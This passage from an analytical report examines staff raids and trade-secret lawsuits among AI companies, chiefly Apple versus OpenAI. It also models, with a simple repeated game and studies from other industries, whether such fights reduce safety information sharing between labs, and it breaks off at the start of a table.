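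OpenAI's contest with DeepMind for staff looked much like its contest with Meta ten years later. In a December 2015 email that became public through Musk's litigation, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's founding team, and suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. OpenAI paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to a New York Times report on its tax filings. Sutskever told the paper that he had turned down offers several times larger.

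Musk and Page had already argued about AI. By Musk's account, Page was not worried about machines overtaking people and called Musk a "speciesist" for worrying. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates one of these arguments to a party in 2013, while The New York Times dates it to 2015. Musk had also tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind. But Page was still friendly toward Musk in March 2014, two months after the purchase, when he said at a TED conference that he would rather leave his money to someone like Musk than to a charity.

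If Musk is right, he and Page already disagreed but fell out only after the hire. But Page has said very little about it in public, and Musk has a motive to say he gave up a close friend to build OpenAI, because he has sued it for betraying its founding purpose. Page may also have minded the new lab more than the loss of one researcher, since Musk had founded it partly to keep Google from dominating AI.

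Google did not sue, and nobody seems to have accused Sutskever of taking files. The friendship ended, but the hire did not stop the two companies from doing business later, and OpenAI began renting computing power from Google in 2025.

### Apple's partnership with OpenAI

Apple and OpenAI were still partners when Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026). Apple had begun building ChatGPT into its software in 2024. In August 2025, less than a year before Apple's suit, xAI sued the two companies together, claiming that this arrangement harmed competition.

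The quarrel between Apple and OpenAI arose over hardware. In 2024 Tang Tan, who had led product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch, co-founded the start-up io Products with other former Apple executives. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it was buying io for about $6.5 billion. Tan became OpenAI's chief hardware officer, and his division hired scores of Apple engineers in the following months. By July 2026 more than 400 former Apple employees worked at OpenAI, according to Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026).

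Apple filed that complaint on 10 July against OpenAI, io, Tan and an electrical engineer named Chang Liu. Apple states in a footnote that the ChatGPT agreement is "not at issue here".

### What Apple alleges

Liu left Apple for OpenAI on 22 January 2026. Apple alleges that he kept a work laptop and discovered in February that a bug still let him into Apple's network storage. He told Alyssa Peng, a colleague still at Apple, that this was "so funny". Over several weeks, while designing hardware for OpenAI, he allegedly downloaded dozens of files, including a compilation of more than a thousand pages. Apple says he also coached Peng on how to copy files without alerting the security team and told her which unannounced products to study before her OpenAI interview. She joined OpenAI in April.

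Apple's allegations against Tan go beyond the "show and tell" interviews. It says he used an internal codename to ask a candidate about the plan for an unannounced product, and warned recruits not to tell Apple where they were going so that they could stay at Apple longer. He and his colleagues allegedly gave recruits an internal document describing Apple's security checks on departing employees. Apple also claims that OpenAI got a supplier to use a secret metal-finishing technique by letting it believe Apple had agreed.

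Much of this comes from messages Apple found on its own laptops, which makes it better evidence than xAI's allegations "on information and belief". But Apple quotes the messages in fragments, which leaves important details unclear. "Actual parts", for example, could mean an unreleased component or something on sale in any shop.

Apple also counts information about its staff and their project assignments as a secret, because a competitor could use it to decide whom to recruit. This position is awkward because Apple earlier defeated Hooked Media's claim over information about Hooked's engineering team.

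Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor quoted in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), says that hiring hundreds of Apple employees is legal in California, but that it would be "a problem for OpenAI" if those employees brought confidential documents and OpenAI was using them.

### A misdirected email

Apple says it wrote to OpenAI in February to ask how OpenAI was keeping Apple's information out of its business, and never got a response. OpenAI replied in *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), posted on 3 August, that Apple's outside lawyers had emailed the wrong person after confusing two Asian surnames, and it published the emails.

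The emails between Apple and OpenAI are less one-sided than OpenAI suggests. On 23 February Gabriel Gross, a lawyer for Apple, emailed OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, with a subject line about former Apple employees at OpenAI keeping confidential information. Thirteen minutes later Gross sent Chang another email, thanking him for a phone call that had never happened. Chang told Apple's in-house lawyers that Gross was lying and asked whether he could deal with someone else.

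Gross explained the next day that he had meant the email about the phone call for Wang, a former Apple employee who had called him and offered to cooperate. If so, the earlier email had gone to the right person. OpenAI also says Apple told it that it was "resolving any issues", but in Gross's email those words describe what Wang had offered to help with. Chang could still reasonably have thought the whole exchange was a mistake, because the attached letter had Wang's name in its file name.

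Neither company seems to have followed up before Apple sued five months later. Chang's suspicion may have come from distrust of Apple or just from being thanked for a call he never made. Either way, a short conversation in February might have led OpenAI to look into Liu's downloads, which Apple says were still going on then.

OpenAI also published messages in which Apple employees asked Liu for help after he had left. On 27 January a former colleague asked him about a plan for shipping products, and he answered. In March he pointed people to a team folder and told them whom to contact, until somebody called the exchange "highly irregular" and asked to leave the thread. These exchanges benefited Apple and make Liu look more like a helpful former colleague than a spy. But they don't explain the alleged downloads, because nobody in them asks him to fetch files from Apple's network.

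OpenAI says former Apple employees often keep access to Apple's files by accident because Apple manages that access badly. Apple says the bug that allows this is rare and that the few other people affected do not appear to have taken anything.

### The court's orders and the countersuit

Asharq Al-Awsat's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026) describes Apple's July lawsuit as an escalation of "already simmering tension". On 3 August Apple asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI and the two men from using its information. Apple also widened its accusations that month, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, and called this "misappropriation at the organizational level".

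Including Liu and Tan, the total is 13 people, about 3 percent of the 400 who moved. A share that small could easily arise without any plan, so Apple's case against OpenAI as a company depends much more on what Tan and other managers told candidates to do.

In a filing on 31 August, OpenAI denied all of Apple's allegations and called the dispute "a mess of Apple's own making". It argued that Apple wanted to slow a competitor and discourage employees from leaving, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Apple Has Only Itself To Blame in Trade-Secret Fight* (2026). OpenAI had made nearly the same argument against xAI.

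On 13 October, Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to give Apple some evidence early, something xAI never got. Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* reports that he called Apple's worries about the preservation of evidence "well-taken". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026), OpenAI had 14 days to produce the guides and scripts it used to interview Apple candidates for its hardware group, along with messages between Liu and Peng. Apple could also question Liu, Tan and Peng under oath.

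Davila refused to give Apple early access to all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, batteries and power management. OpenAI had argued that Apple wanted to rummage through a competitor's files, and he thought this argument "not entirely frivolous". But Apple had already given OpenAI a preliminary list of its own trade secrets.

The two sides' forensic experts disagree about what Liu did. Apple's expert concluded that he used a file containing Apple trade secrets in March 2026, while working for OpenAI. The defendants' expert found no evidence that he had used such a file with any AI platform. That claim is narrower and could be true even if Apple's expert is right.

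The next day Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant the injunction, and OpenAI voluntarily agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues, according to Mendes (2026), in *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*. Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*, reports that OpenAI also agreed to have forensic copies made of 14 employees' devices. OpenAI loses little by promising not to use Apple's secrets if, as it says, it has none. Davila's remark is better evidence that Apple has a serious case, though he has not decided whether anyone stole anything. Later in October he ordered OpenAI to give Apple more information about its recruiting and its employees' devices (AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026)).

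Apple's spokesperson has since said that OpenAI "has already been ordered to stop using Apple's confidential information", as quoted in Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). The October reports describe only a promise, and it is unclear whether Davila later turned it into an order.

On the day it made that promise, OpenAI accused a former employee of taking confidential files about an unreleased product to Apple, and asked for time to investigate (Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*). It said he had sent more than 100 files to personal accounts. Apple replied that it had searched and found nothing belonging to OpenAI, and complained that OpenAI had gone to court without telling it first. OpenAI had made the same complaint about Apple in August.

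OpenAI countersued on 27 November, claiming that Apple obtained its secrets by rehiring this man, who had spent six months at OpenAI and had seen its plans for future devices. OpenAI also accuses Apple of threatening suppliers that work with both companies. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026) reports that Apple denies using the employee to get OpenAI's information or trying to suppress competition.

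OpenAI's broader complaint is that Apple encourages staff to work on personal Apple devices and accounts, makes it hard to separate work from personal material when they leave, and then keeps looking at those accounts. The filing says this lets Apple accuse "virtually any departing employee" of theft, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* (2026). The complaint is probably partly right, since someone who has kept eight years of work in a personal cloud account will find it hard to leave with none of it. But it would not explain downloads made after leaving or requests for prototypes at interviews.

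The complaint is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own accusation. "Given the timing," OpenAI wrote, the man may have joined to steal documents. Yet OpenAI had spent much of the previous year persuading Judge Lin that suspicious timing could not show what xAI's recruits and OpenAI's own recruiters had intended.

Apple and OpenAI were partners before OpenAI began hiring Apple's staff, and they became opponents in court only after more than a year of that hiring. This is the best evidence among these cases that a dispute over staff can start hostility. OpenAI's decision to make devices is a rival explanation, because it caused the hiring and also threatened Apple's main business. Apple had also turned to Google for AI by January 2026, when it chose Gemini models as the basis for a new version of Siri, its voice assistant. Competition over devices would probably have strained the partnership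 anyway, but it seems less likely to have led to this lawsuit without Liu's alleged downloads.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Reuters reported in February 2025 that Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines, had about 30 researchers and engineers, two-thirds of them from OpenAI, her old employer. OpenAI did not sue over losing these employees to a new competitor.

On 14 January 2026, Murati announced that her company had parted ways with its chief technology officer, Barret Zoph. About an hour later, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced that Zoph was returning to OpenAI with two other members of the founding team, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. Simo said the move had been in the works for several weeks.

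Wired reported a claim from someone close to Thinking Machines that Zoph had shared confidential information with competitors, but could not verify it. Simo told OpenAI's staff that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was thinking of leaving, that Murati had fired him on the Wednesday, and that OpenAI did not share her concerns about him. Zoph has denied any unethical conduct and says Thinking Machines fired him only after learning that he was leaving.

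An outsider has no good way to tell who is right from one anonymous accusation and a denial. The company had just lost three founders, which gave it a reason to say it pushed one of them out, and his new employer had a reason to believe the best of him. No lawsuit appears to have followed.

Relations between Altman and Murati may have been poor before the 2026 dispute. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that much of the material he used to argue for Altman's removal as chief executive in 2023 had come from Murati. But she and Altman kept working together for most of the following year, so tracing the dispute back to that episode would be too simple.

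### The five disputes side by side

| Companies | Relations before the hiring | Alleged taking of information | Lawsuit over staff | Relations afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and OpenAI, 2015 | Musk and Page were friends who disagreed about AI | None known | None | The friendship ended, by Musk's account, but the companies later did business |
| Meta and OpenAI, 2025 | Competitors | None known | None | Insults, then hiring in both directions |
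| xAI and OpenAI, 2025 | Enemies, already in court | Source code, by two engineers | Yes, dismissed | Little room to get worse |
| Thinking Machines and OpenAI, 2026 | Founders had left OpenAI | An unverified claim, which Zoph disputes | None known | Unclear |
| Apple and OpenAI, 2026 | Partners, and new competitors in hardware | Dozens of files, by one engineer, and less specific claims about others | Yes, with a trial set for July 2027 | A countersuit |

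xAI and OpenAI are the only pair whose hostility clearly began before their dispute over staff. According to OpenAI, Musk began suing it in February 2024 over matters such as its conversion to a for-profit business. Li left xAI about a year and a half later.

Anger did not always lead to a lawsuit. OpenAI's Mark Chen likened Meta's raid to a burglary, but the company responded by raising pay and did not sue.

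### Suing one employer and sparing others

Losing staff does not seem enough to explain why xAI sued OpenAI. Meta also hired specialists from xAI that summer, and xAI does not appear to have sued Meta. OpenAI lists others who resigned from Musk's companies within a few months, including xAI's general counsel, another senior lawyer, a founder who led engineering teams, and the chief executive of X. It attributes the departures to Musk's management, the workload and doubts about xAI's future. As a rival, OpenAI has an interest in that explanation, but none of the people it lists left to join OpenAI.

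OpenAI also argues that xAI built itself by recruiting from competitors, the practice it now condemns. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Greg Yang came from Microsoft, and Tony Wu and Christian Szegedy came from Google. None of those companies is known to have sued xAI over their departures. This is a good response to xAI's complaint that OpenAI targeted people with experience at a competitor, but it doesn't address the claim that Li copied source code, because nobody has accused the founders of doing that.

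xAI's conduct after suing is more revealing. According to OpenAI, xAI waited five days to serve the complaint, did not notify the lawyers it knew were acting for OpenAI, and more than a week after filing had not asked for a restraining order against OpenAI, though Musk had tweeted about the case. Apple asked for an injunction 24 days after it sued and then pressed for early evidence. xAI had less need to hurry, since it already had a restraining order against Li. But it sued OpenAI without suing Fraiture, and it named people it did not accuse of taking anything. Enmity seems to have influenced whom xAI sued and how it pursued the case, even if the copying gave it a reason to sue.

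Apple has also been selective about whom it sues, and does not appear to have sued Meta for hiring Pang. As far as is known, OpenAI had not sued any company for hiring its staff before Apple sued OpenAI.

### Copied files as the simpler explanation

Companies may sue simply because they find copied files. This explains the cases in the table better than prior hostility does. Both plaintiffs had logs or messages that seemed to show copying, while Google is not known to have found such evidence when Sutskever left for OpenAI, nor OpenAI when the ten researchers left for Meta.

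In older cases too, Waymo and Apple seem to have cared more about the files that engineers allegedly took than about who had hired the engineers. Waymo, a sister company of Google, sued Uber in 2017 after concluding that an engineer had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving to found a start-up that Uber bought. Google's venture fund was an investor in Uber at the time. Apple sued the chip start-up Rivos in 2022 and the phone maker Oppo in 2025, each time alleging that departing engineers had taken documents.

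A company finds copied files only if it looks for them, and it may look harder at people who join a rival it distrusts. Suppose a company loses 100 people to each of two competitors, and 3 percent of each group keep files. If it distrusts the first competitor and examines the laptops of everyone who went there, but only a tenth of those who went to the second, it should expect to find three cases at the first and will probably find none at the second. It could then sue the first in good faith, but its existing distrust would have determined which competitor it sued.

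There is little sign of this at xAI, which says it found Li's copying in a routine review of its logs. It is more plausible at Apple, whose investigation concentrated on people who went to OpenAI, although that focus was reasonable because about 400 people had left Apple for OpenAI.

### Are these lawsuits becoming more common?

Lawsuits between AI companies over departing staff are probably becoming more common, from almost none. No leading AI lab appears to have sued another over departing staff before xAI did so in September 2025. That same month, the data-labelling company Scale AI sued its competitor Mercor and a former employee whom it accused of taking more than 100 documents. Apple and OpenAI have since sued each other.

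Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that attorneys think companies are turning to trade-secret suits because they compete fiercely for engineers and have few other legal ways to protect AI technology. The explanation is sensible, but it is based on the attorneys' impressions rather than a count of cases, and their profession benefits when companies believe it.

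The available counts of trade-secret cases cover all industries. Suits by xAI, X and Scale could account for at most four of the roughly 260 additional cases in federal courts in 2025. AI labs therefore explain almost none of the overall rise, and that rise is weak evidence of a trend among them. Four cases are also too few to distinguish a change in the industry from the habits of a few litigants, since Musk's companies brought three of them.

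Apple's case will probably influence other companies more than xAI's defeat. xAI never reached discovery, but Apple searched its own laptops for old messages before suing, and within about three months of filing, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over its interview scripts. Companies that lose engineers to a rival now have a good reason to search returned laptops before they write to anyone. If they search more, they will find more copied files, whether or not people are taking more than they used to.

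## How could a fight over staff stop rivals from sharing information?

If a fight over staff makes rivals share less, it must do so by changing what people at the labs want, fear or have permission to do, because the fight itself doesn't stop them from talking. Apple's lawsuit doesn't prevent Apple from telling OpenAI about a dangerous security flaw, and two labs are as free to talk after a talent raid as before.

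Suppose Lab B has just hired five researchers from Lab A. Lab A then finds a prompt that gets its own model to explain how to make a weapon, and suspects that Lab B's model has the same fault. Lab A's chief executive, the managers of the team that found the prompt, the security staff and the lawyers may all have a say in whether to warn Lab B, and the raid gives each of them a reason to hesitate.

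### Resentment among leaders

A chief executive may not want to help a rival that has raided their staff. Mark Chen compared Meta's raid to a burglary, and people rarely do favours for someone they think has robbed them. Leaders can be angry without a good reason, and Tim Gardner, a management professor at Vanderbilt, considers this attitude misguided. According to the university's summary of his view, approaching a rival's staff is ethical if it involves no deception or illegality, and companies that object are claiming to own their employees.

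Keeping quiet is also a cheap way for Lab A to retaliate. A lawsuit costs money and invites a countersuit, but if Lab A withholds a warning, nobody outside the lab will know.

Companies retaliate against only some of the rivals that hire from them. In *Interfirm competition for human resources*, Gardner (2005) found that when a single rival took a software company's employees, the company's decision to defend itself or retaliate varied with the characteristics of both the rival and the people it hired. That fits xAI, which sued OpenAI but apparently not Meta. But Gardner studied competition for staff, and a company can fight hard over staff while its engineers keep exchanging technical advice.

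Engineers may not share their leaders' anger. *Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel, 1988) describes informal networks in which engineers help people at competing companies with technical problems. Managers set general guidelines at most, and each engineer decides whom to help. After a raid, an engineer may still be on good terms with a friend who left for the rival, even if the two labs' chief executives no longer speak.

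### Findings that show whom to recruit

Engineers in these networks meet at conferences, judge what the others are good at, and remember whom to call with a difficult problem. A recruiter could use the same information. A helpful answer shows that the person who gave it can do the work, and a detailed report on a new kind of attack may show a recruiter which team at Lab A to approach.

Companies sometimes recruit from the people they work with. In 2015 Uber hired 40 researchers from Carnegie Mellon University to work on self-driving cars. The university was Uber's partner at the time, according to *How to stop rivals from raiding your talent* (Roberts, 2015). Uber could presumably have found many of them through their publications, but working with people is a good way to learn whom to hire.

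Lab A could leave out the names and send everything through one contact, but then Lab B's engineers couldn't call the person who ran the test if they failed to reproduce the result. Removing names also does little to protect researchers who are already famous. Meta didn't need a confidential report to find Lucas Beyer, whose work on the vision transformer was public. A lab has more reason to worry about naming people whose work it seldom publishes, such as those who build its safeguards.

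Von Hippel suggests that engineers help competitors partly to improve their chances of a job there, but protect vital secrets because nobody wants to hire "someone with a penchant for betrayal". A manager might normally welcome that helpfulness, but after a raid may suspect that the most helpful engineer is about to leave.

### Tighter secrecy inside the lab

Lab A may also respond to the raid by restricting what its remaining staff can see. The compartmentalisation that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend can unintentionally reduce sharing. The safety researcher who knows someone at Lab B may lose access to the finding, and colleagues who can still see it may not know whom to call.

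Extra approvals have a similar effect. If a warning needs four people's approval, and each independently approves nine requests in ten, about a third of warnings will never be sent. If each person takes two working days in turn, the rest will arrive more than a week late, by which time the prompt may have spread widely online.

But compartmentalisation could also help labs share information. If Lab A keeps its safety findings separate from its training methods, it can share the findings with less risk of revealing the methods.

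### Lawyers' caution

Once labs start suing each other, any message between them may become evidence. OpenAI has already published Apple employees' messages to Chang Liu. A warning about a dangerous prompt would be more sensitive, because it would show that Lab A knew of the fault on a particular date. If someone later got hurt, their lawyers would want to know what Lab A had done about it.

Lab B's lawyers may not want the warning either. If the warning explains how Lab A's safeguards work and Lab B later builds something similar, Lab A will have a dated record of telling Lab B its secret. A document marked "confidential" would also show that Lab B knew the information was secret, which xAI failed to show about OpenAI in its case against the company.

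Loose sharing could also weaken Lab A's claim to secrecy by casting doubt on whether it took reasonable measures to protect the information. David Levine, a law professor quoted by Roberts, advises companies to limit the distribution of sensitive documents for this reason. The advice matters most when a lab is thinking of suing, because the defendant will look for any time the lab was careless. Lab A's lawyers are therefore likely to be strictest about sharing just after a raid.

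Companies make some legal threats to frighten people rather than to win in court. Roberts thinks most trade-secret threats are bluster, but notes that even a baseless one can warn a competitor away from key staff. An engineer at Lab B who hears about such a threat may avoid all contact with Lab A's staff, including contact that both labs would want.

A good confidentiality agreement would address many of these worries. Lab A can also describe the prompt without explaining its training methods or how its safeguards work. Legal caution therefore explains late or vague warnings better than it explains complete silence.

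### A repeated game with doubtful reciprocity

Lab A may be willing to share information but doubt that Lab B will share in return. A simple repeated game, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how a raid could turn that doubt into a decision to stop sharing.

In each round, both labs decide at the same time whether to share something. Sharing lowers a lab's own payoff by *c* and raises the other lab's by *b*. A payoff in the next round is worth a fraction *d* of the same payoff now. Lab A thinks there is a probability *p* that Lab B is a reciprocator, which shares from the start and continues until Lab A betrays it. Otherwise, Lab B never shares.

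Lab A can share in the first round and keep sharing as long as Lab B does. If Lab B reciprocates, Lab A gains *b* − *c* in every round, worth (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) in total. If Lab B never shares, Lab A loses *c* once and stops sharing.

Or Lab A can refuse to share from the start. It then receives *b* once if Lab B is a reciprocator, and nothing after that.

Sharing pays if its expected value is at least as high:

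*p*(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) − (1 − *p*)*c* ≥ *pb*

Rearranging this gives the confidence that Lab A needs:

*p* ≥ *c* / [(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) + *c* − *b*]

With *b* = 10, *c* = 4 and *d* = 0.6, the threshold is 4/(15 + 4 − 10), or about 0.44. If *c*, the loss from sharing, rises to 5, the threshold rises to 0.67.

| | Cost of sharing | Lab A's confidence in Lab B | Confidence needed | Value of sharing | Value of refusing |
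|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the raid | 4 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 7.4 | 6 |
| The raid makes sharing costlier | 5 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 5.5 | 6 |
| The raid reduces trust | 4 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 3.6 | 4 |

Lab A shares information before the raid and stops in both of the other cases. In the second row, it stops even though its opinion of Lab B hasn't changed. Recruiting risks, extra approvals and legal advice can end the exchange just by making it slightly more burdensome.

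Lab A should also give less weight to future rounds if it starts to think that a lawsuit will soon end all contact. Reducing *d* from 0.6 to 0.5 raises the threshold to 0.67 even if the cost stays at 4.

Resentment is harder to fit into the formula. An angry chief executive may refuse to share even when sharing would leave their own lab better off, partly for the satisfaction of denying Lab B its benefit of 10.

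The game is harsher than real life because a single refusal ends cooperation for good, whereas the engineers von Hippel describes kept no exact account of favours and could presumably overlook a lapse. But the game also makes cooperation look easier than it is, because it assumes that each lab can see whether the other has shared. If Lab B sends no warnings for six months, it may be hiding something or it may have found nothing. Lab A is more likely to suspect that Lab B is hiding something after losing five researchers.

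A safety warning can also benefit the lab that sends it. A disaster involving Lab B's model could bring new restrictions on every lab, or frighten Lab A's customers. If this makes each warning worth 3 to the sender, the sender's net loss falls from 4 to 1, and Lab A needs a confidence of only about 0.07 that Lab B will return the favour. If the benefit were greater than 4, Lab A should send the warning even if it were certain that Lab B would never return the favour.

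### Know-how trading among steelmakers

Von Hippel's main study was of American steel minimills, plants that make steel by melting scrap. He interviewed managers at 11 of about 40 producers, mostly by telephone, including the four largest and six others chosen at random. All ten of these companies said they routinely traded proprietary know-how, in some cases with direct competitors. Some trained a competitor's workers for free or sent people to help it set up unfamiliar equipment.

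The eleventh company, Quanex, did not trade information. Von Hippel had added it because other companies said it behaved differently. Quanex thought it had nothing to learn from the minimills. It considered the makers of specialty steels its real competitors, and said they normally kept their methods secret.

The companies that traded expected something in return, and managers at two of them said that exchanges "must be reciprocal". Von Hippel could not check what interviewees said about their own behaviour, but their accounts were detailed and given independently. The interviews are good evidence that competitors can share valuable knowledge without a formal agreement, but they do not show what happens when one competitor raids another's staff.

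His explanation is close to the game above. He weighs what a company gains by sharing a piece of know-how against the extra profit from keeping it exclusive. Trading is worthwhile in the long run if the gain from sharing is larger, which in the game means that *b* is larger than *c*. Most of the know-how he came across met this condition, because a competent engineer could have worked it out with some time and money.

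Engineers sometimes misjudged what they could safely share. At one steel minimill, they explained a rolling technique to a competitor at an industry meeting. The technique had been earning the company an extra $140 a ton on a shape no other minimill could make, and its sales department was furious. A lab that leaves safety exchanges to its researchers runs a similar risk.

Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they shared most know-how freely, but stopped when an important government contract was coming up and started again after it was awarded. They stopped because the information had become more valuable for a few months, when a competitor no longer had time to work it out independently, not because they had fallen out with each other.

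AI labs are often in that position, since each is usually preparing a new model at the same time as its rivals. If a lab shares less after a raid, the cause may be an approaching release, but an outsider could easily blame the raid.

### Lawsuits and learning among chipmakers

Companies sometimes sue partly to discourage departures. Agarwal, Ganco and Ziedonis (2009), in *Reputations for Toughness in Patent Enforcement*, repeat an account that Intel's chief executive ordered two intellectual-property suits a quarter in the 1980s so that engineers would hesitate to leave with its technology. They tested whether a company's reputation for suing reduces how much competitors learn from the people they hire away.

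Their data covered 447 American semiconductor companies, 1,166 moves by inventors and 270 patent suits from 1973 to 2003. They measured learning by counting how often the hiring company's patents cited those of the inventor's old employer.

Hiring an inventor normally led to more citations, but the increase was smaller if the old employer had often gone to court in the previous five years. Citations fell by about 5 percent per lawsuit per inventor hired at established hiring companies, and by about 10 percent at young, small or privately owned ones. At those rates, five lawsuits would reduce citations after one hire by about 23 percent at an established company and about 41 percent at a start-up.

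These reductions are substantial, but they did not stop the flow of knowledge. The study's estimates imply that an inventor's old employer would have to file about ten suits in five years to offset the extra citations that an established company gained by hiring that one inventor. The typical company in the sample filed far fewer.

Lawsuits also affected companies that were not their targets. The reduction was larger between companies that had faced each other in court, but it remained after the researchers accounted for those pairs. So xAI's suit against OpenAI could in principle have made a third lab more careful about what it learned from former xAI staff.

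The researchers found no significant difference in the effect between California and other states, though they had expected it to be weaker in California, where engineers have a reputation for changing jobs and trading know-how freely. So a local culture of openness may not protect AI labs from the effects of litigation.

The study is weaker evidence about deliberate sharing. A company that cites fewer of a competitor's patents may have learned less, or it may have moved its research away from areas where it could be sued, but neither is the same as refusing to send a warning. The suits were also about patents, which are public. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a company suing over a trade secret has to reveal valuable private information to prove theft, which makes it reluctant to sue. A reputation for trade-secret suits is therefore harder to build, though it may be more frightening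 once a company has one.

### The contacts that people take with them

Departures can also make cooperation easier. A researcher who has worked at both labs knows whom to call at each, and can tell new colleagues whether former colleagues keep their promises. Researchers can also bring their old lab's habits with them. If Lab A always reported faults to other companies, the five researchers who left may expect Lab B to do the same.

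In the game, such contacts increase Lab A's confidence in Lab B. Suppose the raid raises the cost of sharing from 4 to 5, but having five former colleagues at Lab B raises Lab A's confidence from 0.6 to 0.7. Sharing is then worth 7.25 and refusing is worth 7, so Lab A keeps sharing.

The best evidence for this comes from the drug industry. *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (Wagner and Goossen, 2018) follows 42 large drug companies from 1990 to 2005. For each pair of companies in each year, it records whether one had hired the other's inventors in the previous five years and whether the two formed an alliance, for a total of 11,502 observations.

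| | No inventor had moved | At least one inventor had moved |
|---|---|---|
| New alliance for joint research and development | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| New licensing alliance | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Much of the difference in joint research may have other causes. Large companies, for example, have more inventors to lose and more projects to share. When the researchers controlled for size, earlier alliances and similarity of research, the association with joint research was significant only at the 10 percent level. There was no clear association once they also counted other alliances for developing technology. They could not rule out that something else had led to both the hiring and the alliances.

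ESMT Berlin, the business school where Wagner works, is more confident in its press release. It says that a scientist's move makes a research alliance 33 percent more likely, and that alliances involving such scientists produced almost twice as many patents within three years. Even if those figures are right, alliances remained rare, since a 33 percent increase would raise the yearly chance from 1.2 percent to 1.6 percent.

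According to the interviews, negotiations over joint research often fail because each company misunderstands what the other wants. Someone who has worked for both might help by explaining to each what the other wants. ESMT Berlin's *How mobility of R&D workers opens new avenues* reports that managers worried about losing knowledge but also valued the new points of contact. Moves had no effect on licensing, which supports this explanation because licensing an existing drug requires less mutual understanding than developing a new one together.

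The drug companies could be relaxed about losing inventors because their patents stayed behind. One executive told Wagner and Goossen that a departing inventor "can't take those patents with him anyway". This applies less to AI labs, whose researchers often leave with unpatented know-how that the new lab can use immediately. The association was also weaker between companies that already drew on the same technology, and the leading AI labs already know a good deal about each other's work.

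Knowledge can flow back to the company that lost the employee. In strategy+business' *Turnover Alchemy*, law professor Orly Lobel describes a study of 154 semiconductor companies over 15 years. After an employee moved from one company to another, each became more likely to cite the other's patents. The effect was stronger when the companies were far apart, probably because nearby companies had other ways to hear about each other's work. AI labs that recruit in the same few cities would presumably gain less.

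### Does it matter where people go?

How much a firm benefits from an employee's departure depends partly on whether the new employer is a competitor. Somaya, Williamson and Lorinkova (2008) examined moves by patent attorneys between law firms and Fortune 500 companies in *Gone but not lost*. They argued that a law firm can gain when an attorney joins a client, because the attorney may send work back to the old firm. A move to a competing law firm brings no such benefit and does more harm. *Let them go?* (2016), a later article on employees who join competitors, cites the study as evidence that a firm can lose business from its clients through such moves.

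Later research by Somaya and others shows how valuable these contacts can be. The University of Illinois reports that a law firm's business from a client fell by 50 percent when someone from a competing firm joined the client during a period of high staff turnover. The newcomer probably had more influence then over which law firm the client hired. Similarly, if Lab B's safety team consists mostly of people from Lab C, it may call Lab C first about a new danger, rather than Lab A.

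Rival AI labs compete for customers, so most staff moves between them harm the lab that loses the employee. On safety, they are closer to partners, since each can benefit from what the other finds. If a researcher leaves Lab A for Lab B's product team, Lab A may lose sales. But if the researcher joins Lab B's safety team, Lab A may gain a contact it trusts to handle a warning. Labs that raid a rival usually hire for product work.

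Lobel thinks amicable departures can turn former employees into allies, and a lawsuit does the opposite. The restraining order against Xuechen Li, for instance, limited whom he could talk to about generative AI. Even without such an order, someone whose old employer has sued a colleague may think it safest not to call anyone still there.

### Which exchanges between AI labs are most at risk?

None of these studies covers AI labs, so applying them takes some guesswork. Judging by the game, a raid changes a lab's decision only if the lab was already close to the threshold. If Lab A's confidence in Lab B starts at 0.9, it will keep sharing even if the raid raises the cost to 5 and lowers its confidence to 0.7. If its confidence starts at 0.3, it wasn't sharing before the raid.

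A fight over staff probably has little effect on the sharing of training methods, because rival labs rarely share them anyway. A method that saves months of computing time is worth much more to a lab if its rivals don't have it, so labs have little reason to trade such methods even when they are on good terms.

A fight over staff probably wouldn't stop labs from sending each other simple warnings. These take little effort, need not reveal how a model works, and serve the sender's own interest in preventing an accident. Von Hippel mentions chemical companies sharing information about the hazards of dioxin as an example of knowledge that competitors may gain from spreading. A lab would withhold a one-page warning about a weapon only if it were very angry with its rival or its lawyers were very cautious.

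Detailed safety research lies between these extremes and seems the most vulnerable to a fight over staff. To explain why a safeguard failed, Lab A may have to describe how it trained the model, which attacks it tried and who carried them out. Those details could help Lab B improve its product and identify people to recruit, and they could be disputed in a lawsuit. After a raid, Lab A might therefore still send the dangerous prompt but leave out the explanation that Lab B's engineers would need to find similar faults.

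## Have AI labs shared less with each other since the fights began?

A proper answer would require a count of the warnings and test results that each lab sent to each rival before and after June 2025, which nobody has published. Outsiders know only when a few exchanges between labs started or ended, and what reasons people gave.

| Date | Fights over staff | Exchanges between labs |
|---|---|---|
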